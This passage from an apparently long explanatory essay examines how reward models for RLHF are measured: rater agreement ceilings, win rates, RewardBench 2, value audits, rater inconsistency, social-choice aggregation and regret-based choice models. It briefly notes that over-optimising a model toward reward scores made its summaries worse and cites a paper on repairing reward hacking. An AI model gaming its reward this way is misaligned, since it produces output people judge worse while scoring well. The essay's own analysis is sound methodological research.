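If raters are instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and choose as if by coin flip on the other 54%, two raters agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which again makes 73%. The best reward model also correctly predicts a rater's choice on all of the first group and half of the second, so its ceiling is 73%. These two cases are the extremes. If raters are otherwise interchangeable, any other mix of easy and hard pairs that gives 73% agreement has a ceiling between 73% and 84%.

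InstructGPT's reward model, at 72.4% accuracy, could therefore be close to the ceiling or well below it. If the ceiling is 73%, the model predicts nearly everything that can be predicted. If the ceiling is 84%, it has gained about two-thirds of the available improvement over chance (22 of 34 percentage points). Ouyang and colleagues could not easily tell which is the case, because they had only one contractor label most comparisons to save money.

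The same agreement rate can also have very different causes. In the 84% case, all raters might share one preference and choose wrongly on about one pair in six, or 84% might firmly prefer one answer and 16% the other, with nobody making mistakes. Where raters split evenly, they might not care which answer they get, or they might belong to two equal camps with strong opposite preferences. A reward model would give the two answers equal scores in both situations. An engineer could use either answer if nobody cares, but with two camps any single choice will disappoint half the people. Asking the same raters twice would help to separate these cases, since people with firm preferences should repeat their answers and people who are guessing often won't.

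On comparisons that several labelers had judged, Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with a single labeler 72% of the time and with the majority of three labelers 77% of the time. This increase helps to place the ceiling for their data. If labelers disagreed only on pairs where they chose at random, taking the majority would not have raised agreement, because the majority of three random choices is still random. If every pair were equally noisy and researchers chose like another labeler, it should have raised agreement to about 78%. The result is much closer to the second prediction, which suggests a ceiling nearer the top of the range.

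Some pairs are noisier than others. In one study, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Mansoor, 2023) describes one pair of summaries on which annotators split evenly, 11 to 11, and another on which they all chose the same summary.

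Researchers can therefore change both agreement and accuracy by changing which pairs they use. Bai and colleagues tested one reward model on answers of increasing quality. Its accuracy was 74% on answers from their first models, 70% on answers that an earlier reward model had selected, and 67% on answers from models trained with reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell because telling two good answers apart is harder than telling a good answer from a bad one. Bai and colleagues also left out comparisons in which the crowdworker reported only the weakest level of preference, and Stiennon and colleagues left out ties when they calculated agreement with researchers. Both choices are reasonable, but they probably raise the percentages.

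A reward model can exceed the ceiling if its input contains clues about who is choosing. In the study by Bai and colleagues, the crowdworker who chose a reply had also written the conversation so far, and early in the project about 20 people supplied around 80% of the data. A model might learn that someone who writes in a certain style tends to like short replies. It would then predict that person's choices better than a model that predicted only the majority's preference, but the advantage could disappear with new people. Unlike a random split of the comparisons, the test by Ouyang and colleagues guards against this by leaving whole groups of labelers out of training.

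### Preferring one model's answers to another's

The win rate is closest to what most people want to know, which is whether people like what the trained model does. It is measured separately from accuracy, and a good reward model does not guarantee a good win rate. Stiennon and colleagues found that when they pushed a model too hard towards high reward scores, labelers eventually judged its summaries to be worse.

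A win rate depends heavily on which model is used for comparison and how it is prompted. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text from the internet, and without examples it might respond to a question with more questions. Part of the 85% therefore reflects preferences that hardly anyone would dispute, such as wanting a question to be answered.

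Human-written summaries are sometimes easy to beat. In the Reddit study, the people who wrote the posts also wrote the summaries, adding a line or two for other readers without trying to impress a labeler. For news articles, labelers preferred the article's first three sentences to the dataset's reference summary.

Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose both sides of conversations between a person and an assistant, and crowdworkers preferred the model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. The researchers advise caution about this result because they thought many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions" and many of the conversations were unrealistic. The win rates against writers also did not fit the rankings of the same models in the crowdworkers' own conversations, probably because the prompts were different. The same group of raters may therefore rank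 two models differently on different sets of prompts.

Labelers' choices also depend on their instructions. The researchers asked labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when comparing answers to train InstructGPT, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If a customer asked for a persuasive but misleading advertisement, a labeler could prefer the advertisement during training and a refusal during evaluation without changing her mind. Both choices would count as her "preference", even though she had applied different standards. The trained model still beat GPT-3 so often in the evaluation that the two standards probably favour the same answers in most cases, or GPT-3 did badly by both.

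The win rates give good support to the guidance claim that the labelers prefer the trained model's answers to the alternatives tested. Ouyang and colleagues found that a second group of labelers, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Applying the claim to the people who use the model requires a further inference, because the customers who wrote the prompts did not judge the answers, and the labelers could not see what the answers were for. A customer who needed a product description to fit a small label might have chosen a different answer than the labeler did.

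On this point the design used by Bai and colleagues is better, because the person who asked the question also judged the reply. But crowdworkers were paid to have conversations, and few had to rely on the advice they received. Someone who needed the information would have clicked on the links in a reply, but Bai and colleagues note that crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work.

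### Testing reward models for correctness

Because raters disagree, some researchers now test reward models on questions where one answer is right. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real conversations with chatbots. In five of its six parts, a reward model scores one right answer and three wrong ones for each prompt, and gets credit if it scores the right one highest. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

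The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score in the paper, 84.1. Later models may well have passed this 2025 score. The score is unrelated to the 84% ceiling above, which concerns pairs of answers and people's choices.

| Part | Prompts | How the researchers decided which answers were right | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate | 84.6 |
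| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | A majority vote proposed the right answer, and the researchers checked every item | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied written criteria, and the researchers checked every item | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | A language model altered the prompt to produce wrong answers that were off topic | 98.4 |
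| Ties | 102 | The researchers wrote the items with help from AI models | 81.2 |

These scores are not directly comparable with accuracies on pairs. If a reward model had the same independent chance of ranking the right answer above each wrong one, a score of 66.3% would correspond to about 87% on pairs. The overall score gives the six parts equal weight, so one prompt in the Ties part counts almost five times as much as one in the Focus part.

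Malik and colleagues chose to measure correctness rather than preference because they wanted to test skills that matter when engineers use a reward model. They also point out that benchmarks based on people's choices have to treat somebody's subjective preferences as the target. Their choice suits their purpose, but it means that RewardBench 2 doesn't directly measure preference. A reward model could predict people's choices perfectly and still lose marks on the benchmark wherever people prefer a confident mistake. A high score is therefore evidence that a reward model favours correct answers, but only indirect evidence that it has learned what anyone prefers.

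One prompt in the Ties part asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven right answers. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers. A model could therefore lose marks for having learned that most people like blue much more than orange. That is appropriate if the user wants a fact, but it would be a strange way to test whether a model has learned people's colour preferences.

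Some labels are also more direct evidence of correctness than others. A program can check whether an answer contains the letter u. Two language models that agree on a historical claim may both be making the same mistake, and Malik and colleagues only spot-checked those labels. The Safety part depends on a view about which requests a model should refuse. The researchers tried to avoid cases where users might disagree, which makes the labels easier to defend but leaves out the cases where people's values differ most.

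Unlike many benchmark builders, Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predict results on other tests. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt in seven such tests, and each of 113 reward models picked one. The reward models' average results correlated strongly (0.87) with their RewardBench 2 scores. However, most of the seven tests were about mathematics, programming, factual questions or following exact instructions, so the benchmark mainly predicted how well a reward model picks correct answers elsewhere.

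The scores were much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. The researchers trained one language model with each of 17 reward models. Reward models with low scores on the benchmark tended to give worse results, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. Some high-scoring reward models often failed to improve the language model at all because engineers had built them from a different starting model. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used in the reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found the same weakness in other benchmarks and advise engineers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of just using that model. A reward model's accuracy is therefore not enough to support a guidance claim about a system trained on it, even when the labels mark correct answers and nobody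 disputes them.

### Whether the questions cover people's values

None of the three measurements shows whether the researchers asked about the things people care about. About two-thirds of the Reddit posts in the summarisation study concerned relationships, and 45.6% of the customer prompts for InstructGPT's reward model were requests to generate text, such as a story. This data is reasonable for training a summariser or a writing assistant, but it covers little of what people mean by human values.

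In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to measure which human values the dataset from Bai and colleagues covers. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for articles on human values and grouped the values they found into seven categories. Five researchers then assigned one category to each of 6,501 items sampled from the dataset.

| Category | Share of items |
|---|---|
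| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

When all five annotators labelled the same 200 items, their agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They applied the categories consistently, but that doesn't make the categories values. Obi and colleagues define information seeking, the largest category in the audit, as looking for information for a specific use. That makes it a means to something else, so it would not be a value under the definition of values as criteria that are "not merely instrumental". A person who asks how to appeal against an eviction is seeking information, but what she cares about is probably her home or fair treatment.

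The audit also does not show which values the crowdworkers favoured. Obi and colleagues drew on both the replies crowdworkers chose and the ones they rejected, and each item includes the conversation before the reply. A conversation about prisoners' rights could therefore count towards justice whichever reply the crowdworker picked. The 3.1% shows that few items were mainly about justice or rights, but it does not show that crowdworkers gave these values little weight.

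The figures are still useful as evidence about content. If two-thirds of the items are about finding things out, a reward model can reach a high overall accuracy while predicting choices about justice badly. Justice makes up 3.1% of the test data, so a drop from 75% to 50% accuracy on those items would lower overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Even a small share of a large dataset can be enough to learn from. If the sample is typical, about 5,000 of the dataset's roughly 170,000 comparisons concern justice or rights, several times as many as Christiano and colleagues used to teach a robot to do backflips. But a comparison is informative only if its two replies differ in a way that matters for justice. Two replies about prisoners' rights may take the same position and differ only in their grammar. To learn about the crowdworkers' values from their choices, an auditor would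 have to label how the replies in each pair differ, then check which reply the crowdworkers chose.

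## Checking whether raters hold stable preferences, and whose they are

A crowdworker who chose the reply that defended prisoners' rights may care about prisoners' rights, or she may have no view and have picked a reply because the task required one. A single choice fits both explanations, so researchers have to ask her again to learn which is right.

### Four ways to ask again

Ghafouri and colleagues describe four checks. In the simplest, a rater sees the same pair of replies twice, with enough other items in between that she is unlikely to remember her first answer. Suppose she picks the same reply on 80% of the repeated pairs. If she has a firm preference on some pairs and guesses on the rest, her guesses match half the time, so she must be guessing on about 40% of the pairs. If a is the share of repeats on which she agrees with herself, the share of guesses is:

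2 × (1 − a)

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of the items, with at least 20 others in between, and giving each rater at least 15 to 20 repeats. For 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds only $250 to a bill of $5,000. However, 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of one rater's consistency. If a rater gives the same answer on 80% of them, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. The estimate is more precise for a whole group of raters.

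Researchers can also reword an item without changing its content, for example from "Is this response helpful?" to "Does this response assist the user effectively?" If a rater's answer changes, she may be reacting to the wording.

Swapping the order of the two replies when a pair is repeated can show that a rater is choosing by position, which an exact repeat can't. A rater who always picks the reply on the left agrees with herself on every exact repeat but contradicts herself on every swapped pair. A rater who guesses agrees with herself about half the time in both cases, so agreement well below 50% on swapped pairs suggests that a rater is choosing by position.

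Finally, researchers can compare a rater's answers to related items. A rater who objects to one reply because it reveals private information should object to other replies that do the same. This check is the hardest to interpret, because researchers have to decide which items belong together, and a rater may have good reasons to treat those items differently.

### Answers without an opinion, and opinions formed on the spot

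Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, the correlation between their answers was low on several issues. He concluded that many of them had no stable opinion. People may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and later researchers found that adding a "don't know" option changes the results considerably. But a low correlation alone does not prove that someone lacks an opinion, because a person whose opinion has not changed can still answer a vague question differently each time.

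Other people form a preference only when they are asked for one. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared people's choices between gambles with the amounts they bid for them. Many people chose the gamble that was more likely to win but bid more for the one with the larger prize. For example, someone might choose an 80% chance of £10 over a 10% chance of £90 but put a higher price on the second. No single ranking of the two gambles fits both answers. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time.

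A recent experiment with chatbots allows a similar comparison. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 study of 1,500 people, most of whom went on to rate chatbots' answers. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited them back two years later for *PRISM-X*, and 530 accepted. In each trial, a participant talked with four anonymous models about one topic. She then rated each conversation on a slider, ranked the models, and stated the most she would pay for a weekly subscription to each.

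The model a participant rated highest also came first in their ranking in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. A system that had learned a participant's ratings perfectly would therefore still name the wrong favourite in almost a third of their rankings. Ratings and prices agreed on the top model 72.3% of the time. Some of the disagreements must be near-ties, where the participant hardly cared which model came first, so these figures don't mean that about 30% of preferences reversed.

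Participants' general views seem more stable. In 2023 they described in a few sentences how they wanted AI to behave. When Kirk, Liu and colleagues showed them these descriptions in 2025, 92.0% agreed that they still applied. However, 46.8% of participants edited their description when they had the chance. Agreement is also weaker evidence than a new description written from scratch would have been, because it is easy to agree with one's own words.

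A preference formed on the spot can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, and engineers can reasonably train on it. Training on her answers becomes a problem when they depend on something a model should not learn, such as which reply was on the left.

### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two datasets. In PRISM, participants rated answers by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. In the other, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), people rated prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

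Neither dataset was designed to test repeated ratings, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for accidental repeats. They used a language model to measure similarity in meaning and found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. The two scores differed by at least 15 points, which they counted as inconsistent, in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). In the most striking case, one PRISM participant gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

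Both totals include pairs on which a consistent person could give different scores. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the participant rated two different answers, and one may have been better.

The PluriHarms total comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues expected different scores on four of the seven. In one of these, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps about pupils. The average harm scores were 28 and 51. Someone who scored them 25 and 50 counts toward the 240 inconsistencies, even though the researchers thought the second prompt should score higher.

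The size of the PRISM sample is also unclear. The main analysis has only 683 pairs, but a robustness check in the same paper lists 43,933 at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent. The paper does not explain the difference. The larger number may include pairs of different models' answers to one prompt, which participants had good reason to score differently. The paper also reports that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs. That figure fits the larger sample much better than the smaller one, so it may also be based partly on such pairs.

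The three PluriHarms pairs that the researchers judged equivalent are better evidence.

| What both prompts ask about | Average harm scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

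Across these pairs, 70.8% of the differences were 15 points or less, and 16.7% were more than 30. One person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. This suggests that wording has a large effect on a minority of harm ratings. That conclusion holds only if the paired prompts are equivalent, which one researcher decided alone. One reactor prompt asks how to increase reactivity rapidly, and the other asks how to maximise power output, which may sound more like ordinary engineering.

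### What the exact repeats show

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The other four were measurement errors, such as a score of 91 for an answer that only repeated the user's message.

These cases cannot show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for having scores at least 15 points apart. If participants scored another 1,000 exact repeats consistently, the 44 would be about 4% of the total. If they scored only another 44 consistently, the share would be half. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate these rates.

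They also sorted the cases by their own judgment, without direct evidence of what participants were thinking. They reasoned that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting or a thank-you, so they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. They then cite the strong link between type of content and category as a sign that the categories are meaningful, but their reasoning already made that link very likely. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political values, so the repeats provide little evidence about the judgments that matter most for a claim about values.

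Some of the "repeats" may have been rated at the same time rather than on separate occasions. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM showed participants two answers from the same model side by side, and a model can produce the same answer twice. In one of the 44 cases, a participant gave 100 and 50 to identical replies about the investment tips she had just received. Two separate conversations are unlikely to have led to exactly the same reply, so she probably saw both copies at once. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues report a spike in scores at 50, where the slider stayed if nobody moved it, so she may have scored one copy and ignored the other.

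An untouched slider cannot explain every case. One participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Still, researchers testing stability over time should check when each rating was made and whether the participant moved the slider.

### Dropping the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms rater to find out whether inconsistency matters for training. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much a rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in a random set of prompts scored by the same rater. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Most raters had ratios below 1, so their scores varied somewhat less within a theme.

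Raters with below-average ratios gave higher harm scores, and the correlation between ratio and average harm score was −0.65. The gap between the more consistent half and the less consistent half was 13.2 points. According to the paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters shifts average scores by over 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

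The abstract also says that filtering changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation behind this result, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted scores above 50 as "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 prompts changed label when the raters came only from the consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. The paper doesn't show how these counts lead to 18.6%. If the percentage combines both, dropping the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of labels. Some prompts must be close to the dividing line, so it would also help to know how many labels change when researchers drop half the raters at random.

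The bigger problem is that the ratio doesn't compare repeated answers. It measures how spread out a person's scores are, and people whose scores are near the top of the scale have little room to vary. Suppose two raters score the same five prompts about self-harm:

| | Scores | Variance | Ratio if random prompts have a variance of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 90, 95, 95, 100, 100 | 14 | 0.01 |
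| Second rater | 30, 50, 70, 90, 100 | 656 | 0.66 |

If both raters would repeat their own scores exactly next month, they are equally stable, and the second only draws more distinctions between mild and serious prompts. Dividing by each rater's usual variation corrects for someone who scores everything near 90, but not for someone who puts one theme at the top of the scale and other themes lower. Part of the correlation of −0.65 could therefore come from the limits of the scale.

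Guessing could produce the same correlation. Random scores average about 50, so a guesser looks permissive on prompts that attentive raters score around 80. Dropping high-ratio raters improves the data if they were guessing, but if they were drawing careful distinctions, it removes people with a less strict view of harm and treats the remaining opinions as the reliable ones. The results show that the choice of raters can change the labels, but not that filtering makes the labels more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering improves a reward model.

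### Objections and replies

One objection that Ghafouri and colleagues consider is that better statistical models could account for the inconsistency, for example by estimating how reliable each rater is. They reply that the causes need different remedies, since engineers should discard a guess, rewrite a confusing question and keep a firm preference. This reply is convincing, because a model fitted to one answer per item has little information about why a rater chose as she did. They also reply that standard noise models cannot easily handle inconsistency that leans towards permissive ratings. This is less convincing, because a model that allows for some guessing would predict such a lean.

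Another objection is that raters were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that contradictions persist among raters who pass attention checks and vary with the content. But someone can pass an attention check and still skim a greeting. Whether raters were inattentive may not matter much for judging a claim, because a careless click is no better evidence of a preference than a non-attitude is.

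A third objection is that errors average out over many ratings. The three equivalent pairs in PluriHarms suggest that this is partly true. In the pair about apps, more than a fifth of raters changed their score by over 30 points, but the averages differed by only 1.1 points. In the reactor pair, the average changed by 15 points, a difference that adding more raters would not remove. Averaging also can't reveal preferences that individuals never had, which matters if engineers want to adapt a system to each user.

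The website of the conference that accepted the paper lists it under a different title, *Position: Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, with a milder abstract. That abstract says the assumption of genuine preferences "warrants systematic examination", whereas the full paper's abstract says responses often do not reflect genuine preferences. The evidence supports the milder version, because it shows that some ratings are unstable and that researchers rarely collect the repeat ratings needed to find out how many.

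### When raters understand the question differently

A rater can pass all four checks and still not be answering the question the researchers had in mind. When judging whether a reply to someone whose father is ill is "helpful", one rater may look for accurate information about treatment, another for comfort, and a third for advice on whom to call. Each may apply their own standard consistently. If engineers combine their answers, the reward model learns a mixture of three standards, all labeled "helpful".

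This is different from a disagreement about values. The three raters might all agree that one reply is more informative and another more comforting, in which case asking about each quality separately would remove the disagreement. Raters who want different things will still disagree after the researchers clarify the question. Researchers can find differing interpretations by asking raters to explain their choices or by comparing groups statistically. If two groups give similar scores overall but very different scores to one item, they may understand that item differently.

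Like Bai and colleagues, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues wanted people to apply their own standards, so they didn't define a good answer for PRISM participants. This makes the scores harder to interpret. The researchers admit that some participants may have favoured a bad model because it was more entertaining to talk to. They also found that the qualities participants called important in a survey beforehand correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. The correlations may be weak partly because of the topics discussed, since someone who cares about safety has no reason to mention it after asking for a recipe.

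### How pooling raters can change the winner

Even if every rater has a stable preference and understands the question the same way, engineers still have to combine different people's preferences. Suppose 51% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, the other 49% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. A beats both B and C with 51% of the choices, and everyone prefers B to C.

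| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average win rate | Fitted Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% against B, 51% against C | 0.51 | 0 |
| B | 49% against A, 100% against C | 0.745 | 0.71 |
| C | 49% against A, 0% against B | 0.245 | −0.80 |

If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, fitting a Bradley–Terry model makes each answer's predicted average win rate match its real one. The answer with the highest average win rate therefore gets the highest score. Here that answer is B, even though 51% of raters choose A over B. The fitted scores imply that only 33% would.

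If engineers had compared only A and B, A would have come first. Adding C puts B ahead of A because B beats C by a much wider margin than A does, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) relates such problems to social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision. In that field, A is called the Condorcet winner because it beats every other option head to head. B wins under the Borda count, which gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. B isn't obviously the wrong choice, since nearly half the raters put A last, while everyone puts B first or second. But an engineer who reports that people prefer B should say which rule produced that result. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), every method of learning from preferences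 "implicitly defines a collective decision rule", even if the engineers didn't mean to choose one.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the link to the Borda count is general. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is or how she understood the question. When hidden context varies, standard preference learning combines the answers by Borda count, so it tends to give too little weight to people who care a lot.

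One of their examples concerns students who ask a chatbot about college. Low-income students care a lot about hearing of Pell Grants, a form of US government aid, but they are a minority. Suppose that mentioning the grants makes an answer worth 10 points more to 20% of students and 1 point less to the other 80%, who find it a distraction. The average student gains:

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

Yet 80% of students choose the answer without the grants, so a reward model gives that answer the higher score. The comparisons record how many people prefer each answer, but not how much it matters to each of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a model estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that engineers can see where a single score would hide disagreement.

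Voting theory has to be adapted before it applies to reward models. Dai and Fleisig point out that an election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists usually assume that every voter ranks all of them. A reward model has to score answers that nobody has seen, using judgments from raters who each saw only a few other answers. Dai and Fleisig distinguish predicting preferences about new answers from combining the preferences of people who disagree, and they argue that researchers have worked almost entirely on the first.

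They also adapt some of the standard requirements for voting rules to reward models, but their version of the Condorcet requirement changes its meaning because it compares answers by the average strength of people's preferences. In the Pell Grant example, that average favours mentioning the grants, while the majority prefers not to. A system could therefore meet the new requirement while overruling the majority, which the original requirement was meant to prevent.

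### Who the raters are

A claim about human preferences also depends on which humans took part. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues compare PRISM's participants with the raters in earlier studies, using whatever personal details those raters gave.

| Study | People who gave details | Live in the US | Have a degree | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 21 | 60% | 85% | 43% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 19 | 17% | 89% | 32% |
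| Bai and colleagues | 28 | 100% | 71% | 68% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 26% | 59% | 65% |

PRISM is far larger, and its participants were born in 75 countries. It includes samples of about 300 people each from the UK and the US, chosen to match the census on age, sex and ethnicity. But 48% of all participants live in those two countries, and only 4% were born in Asia outside the Middle East. All participants came from one website for paid online work, and about 99% of the text is in English. It would therefore be misleading to say that the data represent 75 countries.

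The choice of participants affected which of PRISM's 21 models ranked highest. One version of Llama, Meta's language model, fell seven places among participants from Asia, and one version of Mistral rose seven places among those from Africa. Some of this may be chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random groups of 100 people were noisy, and PRISM had only 60 participants born in Asia. A more robust result is that no model suited everyone. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others.

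PluriHarms covers disagreement about harm well, but its raters all live in the US, and they judged only English prompts, not a model's replies. A reward model trained on these ratings could support a claim about how people like these raters judge requests. It would be weak evidence about what people in Nigeria or Japan consider harmful.

PRISM-X tested whether people prefer answers from a model adapted to their own earlier ratings. When participants saw one answer from each of four models, they chose the individually adapted model 31.8% of the time, a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings 28.5%, the original model 22.0%, and a model given a description of the participant in its instructions 17.7%. On the 100-point scale, the adapted model scored only 1.5 points more than the pooled one.

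The small gap may mean that participants mostly liked the same things, or that about 49 ratings per person were too few to learn how their preferences differed. Either way, ratings from 2023 helped produce models that the same people preferred in 2025, so the ratings can't have been mostly noise. But part of the improvement came from longer answers, and learning to write longer answers is much simpler than learning a person's values.

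Kirk, Liu and colleagues also tested whether a language model could stand in for the participants. They gave GPT-4o each person's profile and asked it to rank the four models as that person would. It picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time when it read that person's conversations, and 32.3% when it held its own conversations. Guessing would score 25%, and participants' own ratings matched their rankings 68.8% of the time. Averaged over all participants, the simulated rankings came very close to the real ones, but this is a fairly easy test with only four models to compare.

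## Checking the assumed link between preference and choice

A rater can understand the question and answer it consistently, yet not choose in the way engineers assume. If their model of choice is wrong, engineers can infer the wrong preferences from consistent answers. The Bradley–Terry model does not specify what people are scoring, which matters most when they compare clips of behaviour, because a clip shows only part of a task.

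### Two ways to score a clip

Most engineers who learn from clips, including Christiano and colleagues, have assumed that people add up the reward for each step:

score = r₁ + r₂ + ... + rₙ

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall regret. Let V\* be the total reward that an ideal agent could expect from a given situation, and Q\* the total it could expect if it first took the action in the clip. The score is then minus the total regret:

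score = −[(V\*₁ − Q\*₁) + (V\*₂ − Q\*₂) + ... + (V\*ₙ − Q\*ₙ)]

The summed-reward and regret models both put their scores into the Bradley–Terry formula, but they can make opposite predictions. Suppose a lottery ticket costs £2 and has a 1% chance of winning £100, so buying one loses £1 on average. In one clip a robot buys a ticket and wins, and in another it keeps its money. If £1 counts as one unit of reward, the summed rewards are 98 and 0, so the summed-reward model predicts that practically everyone will prefer the clip with the win. The regrets are 1 and 0, so the regret model predicts that only 27% will. It predicts the same 27% if the ticket loses, because the decision to buy was equally bad.

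The models can also disagree when nothing depends on luck. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall, which ends just before the crash, and another of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape costs anything within the clip, so the summed-reward model favours the car that is about to crash. In tasks without chance, the regret of a clip simplifies to:

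V\*(start) − summed reward − V\*(end)

The regret model therefore takes account of where a clip starts and where it leaves the agent.

### Which model fits people's choices better

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost $1 or $2. Participants practised driving the van and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

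As in the study by Yuan and colleagues, the experimenters supplied the reward function, so they could test the choice models without guessing what participants wanted. They fitted only a scaling factor for each model and measured its average penalty on choices they had held back.

| Model | Average penalty | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
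| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to choose the clip that improved the van's position more, with a correlation of about 0.3. This is more direct evidence that they looked beyond the rewards within the clips.

The study does not test the lottery example, because nothing in the van game depended on chance. People who judge a clip by its reward plus the position it reaches, whether or not luck played a part, would make the same choices in this game as people who judge the quality of the decisions. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and on how researchers ask the question.

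*SP3O* (2026) points out that the regret model also assumes raters know or can estimate how each action compares with the best one, and it proposes an intermediate model that requires less knowledge. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea of regret to text, arguing that people judge unfinished reasoning by where it seems to lead. That is plausible, but choices about a van are weak evidence for it.

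Some researchers now build the finding into simulated raters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this approach in the expectation that such raters will resemble real people more closely. This is reasonable for testing an algorithm, but the results can't provide further evidence that people choose this way.

### What summed reward cannot recover

A choice model can also fail when people choose exactly as it assumes. Knox and colleagues prove that when people choose by summed reward, even an unlimited number of their choices may not reveal which behaviour is best in three kinds of case.

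As in the earlier coin-toss example, choices made without errors can leave the size of the rewards unknown. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. People who choose by summed reward rank the three results in the same order whether the win is worth 9 or 11, but the risk is worth taking only if the win is worth more than 10.

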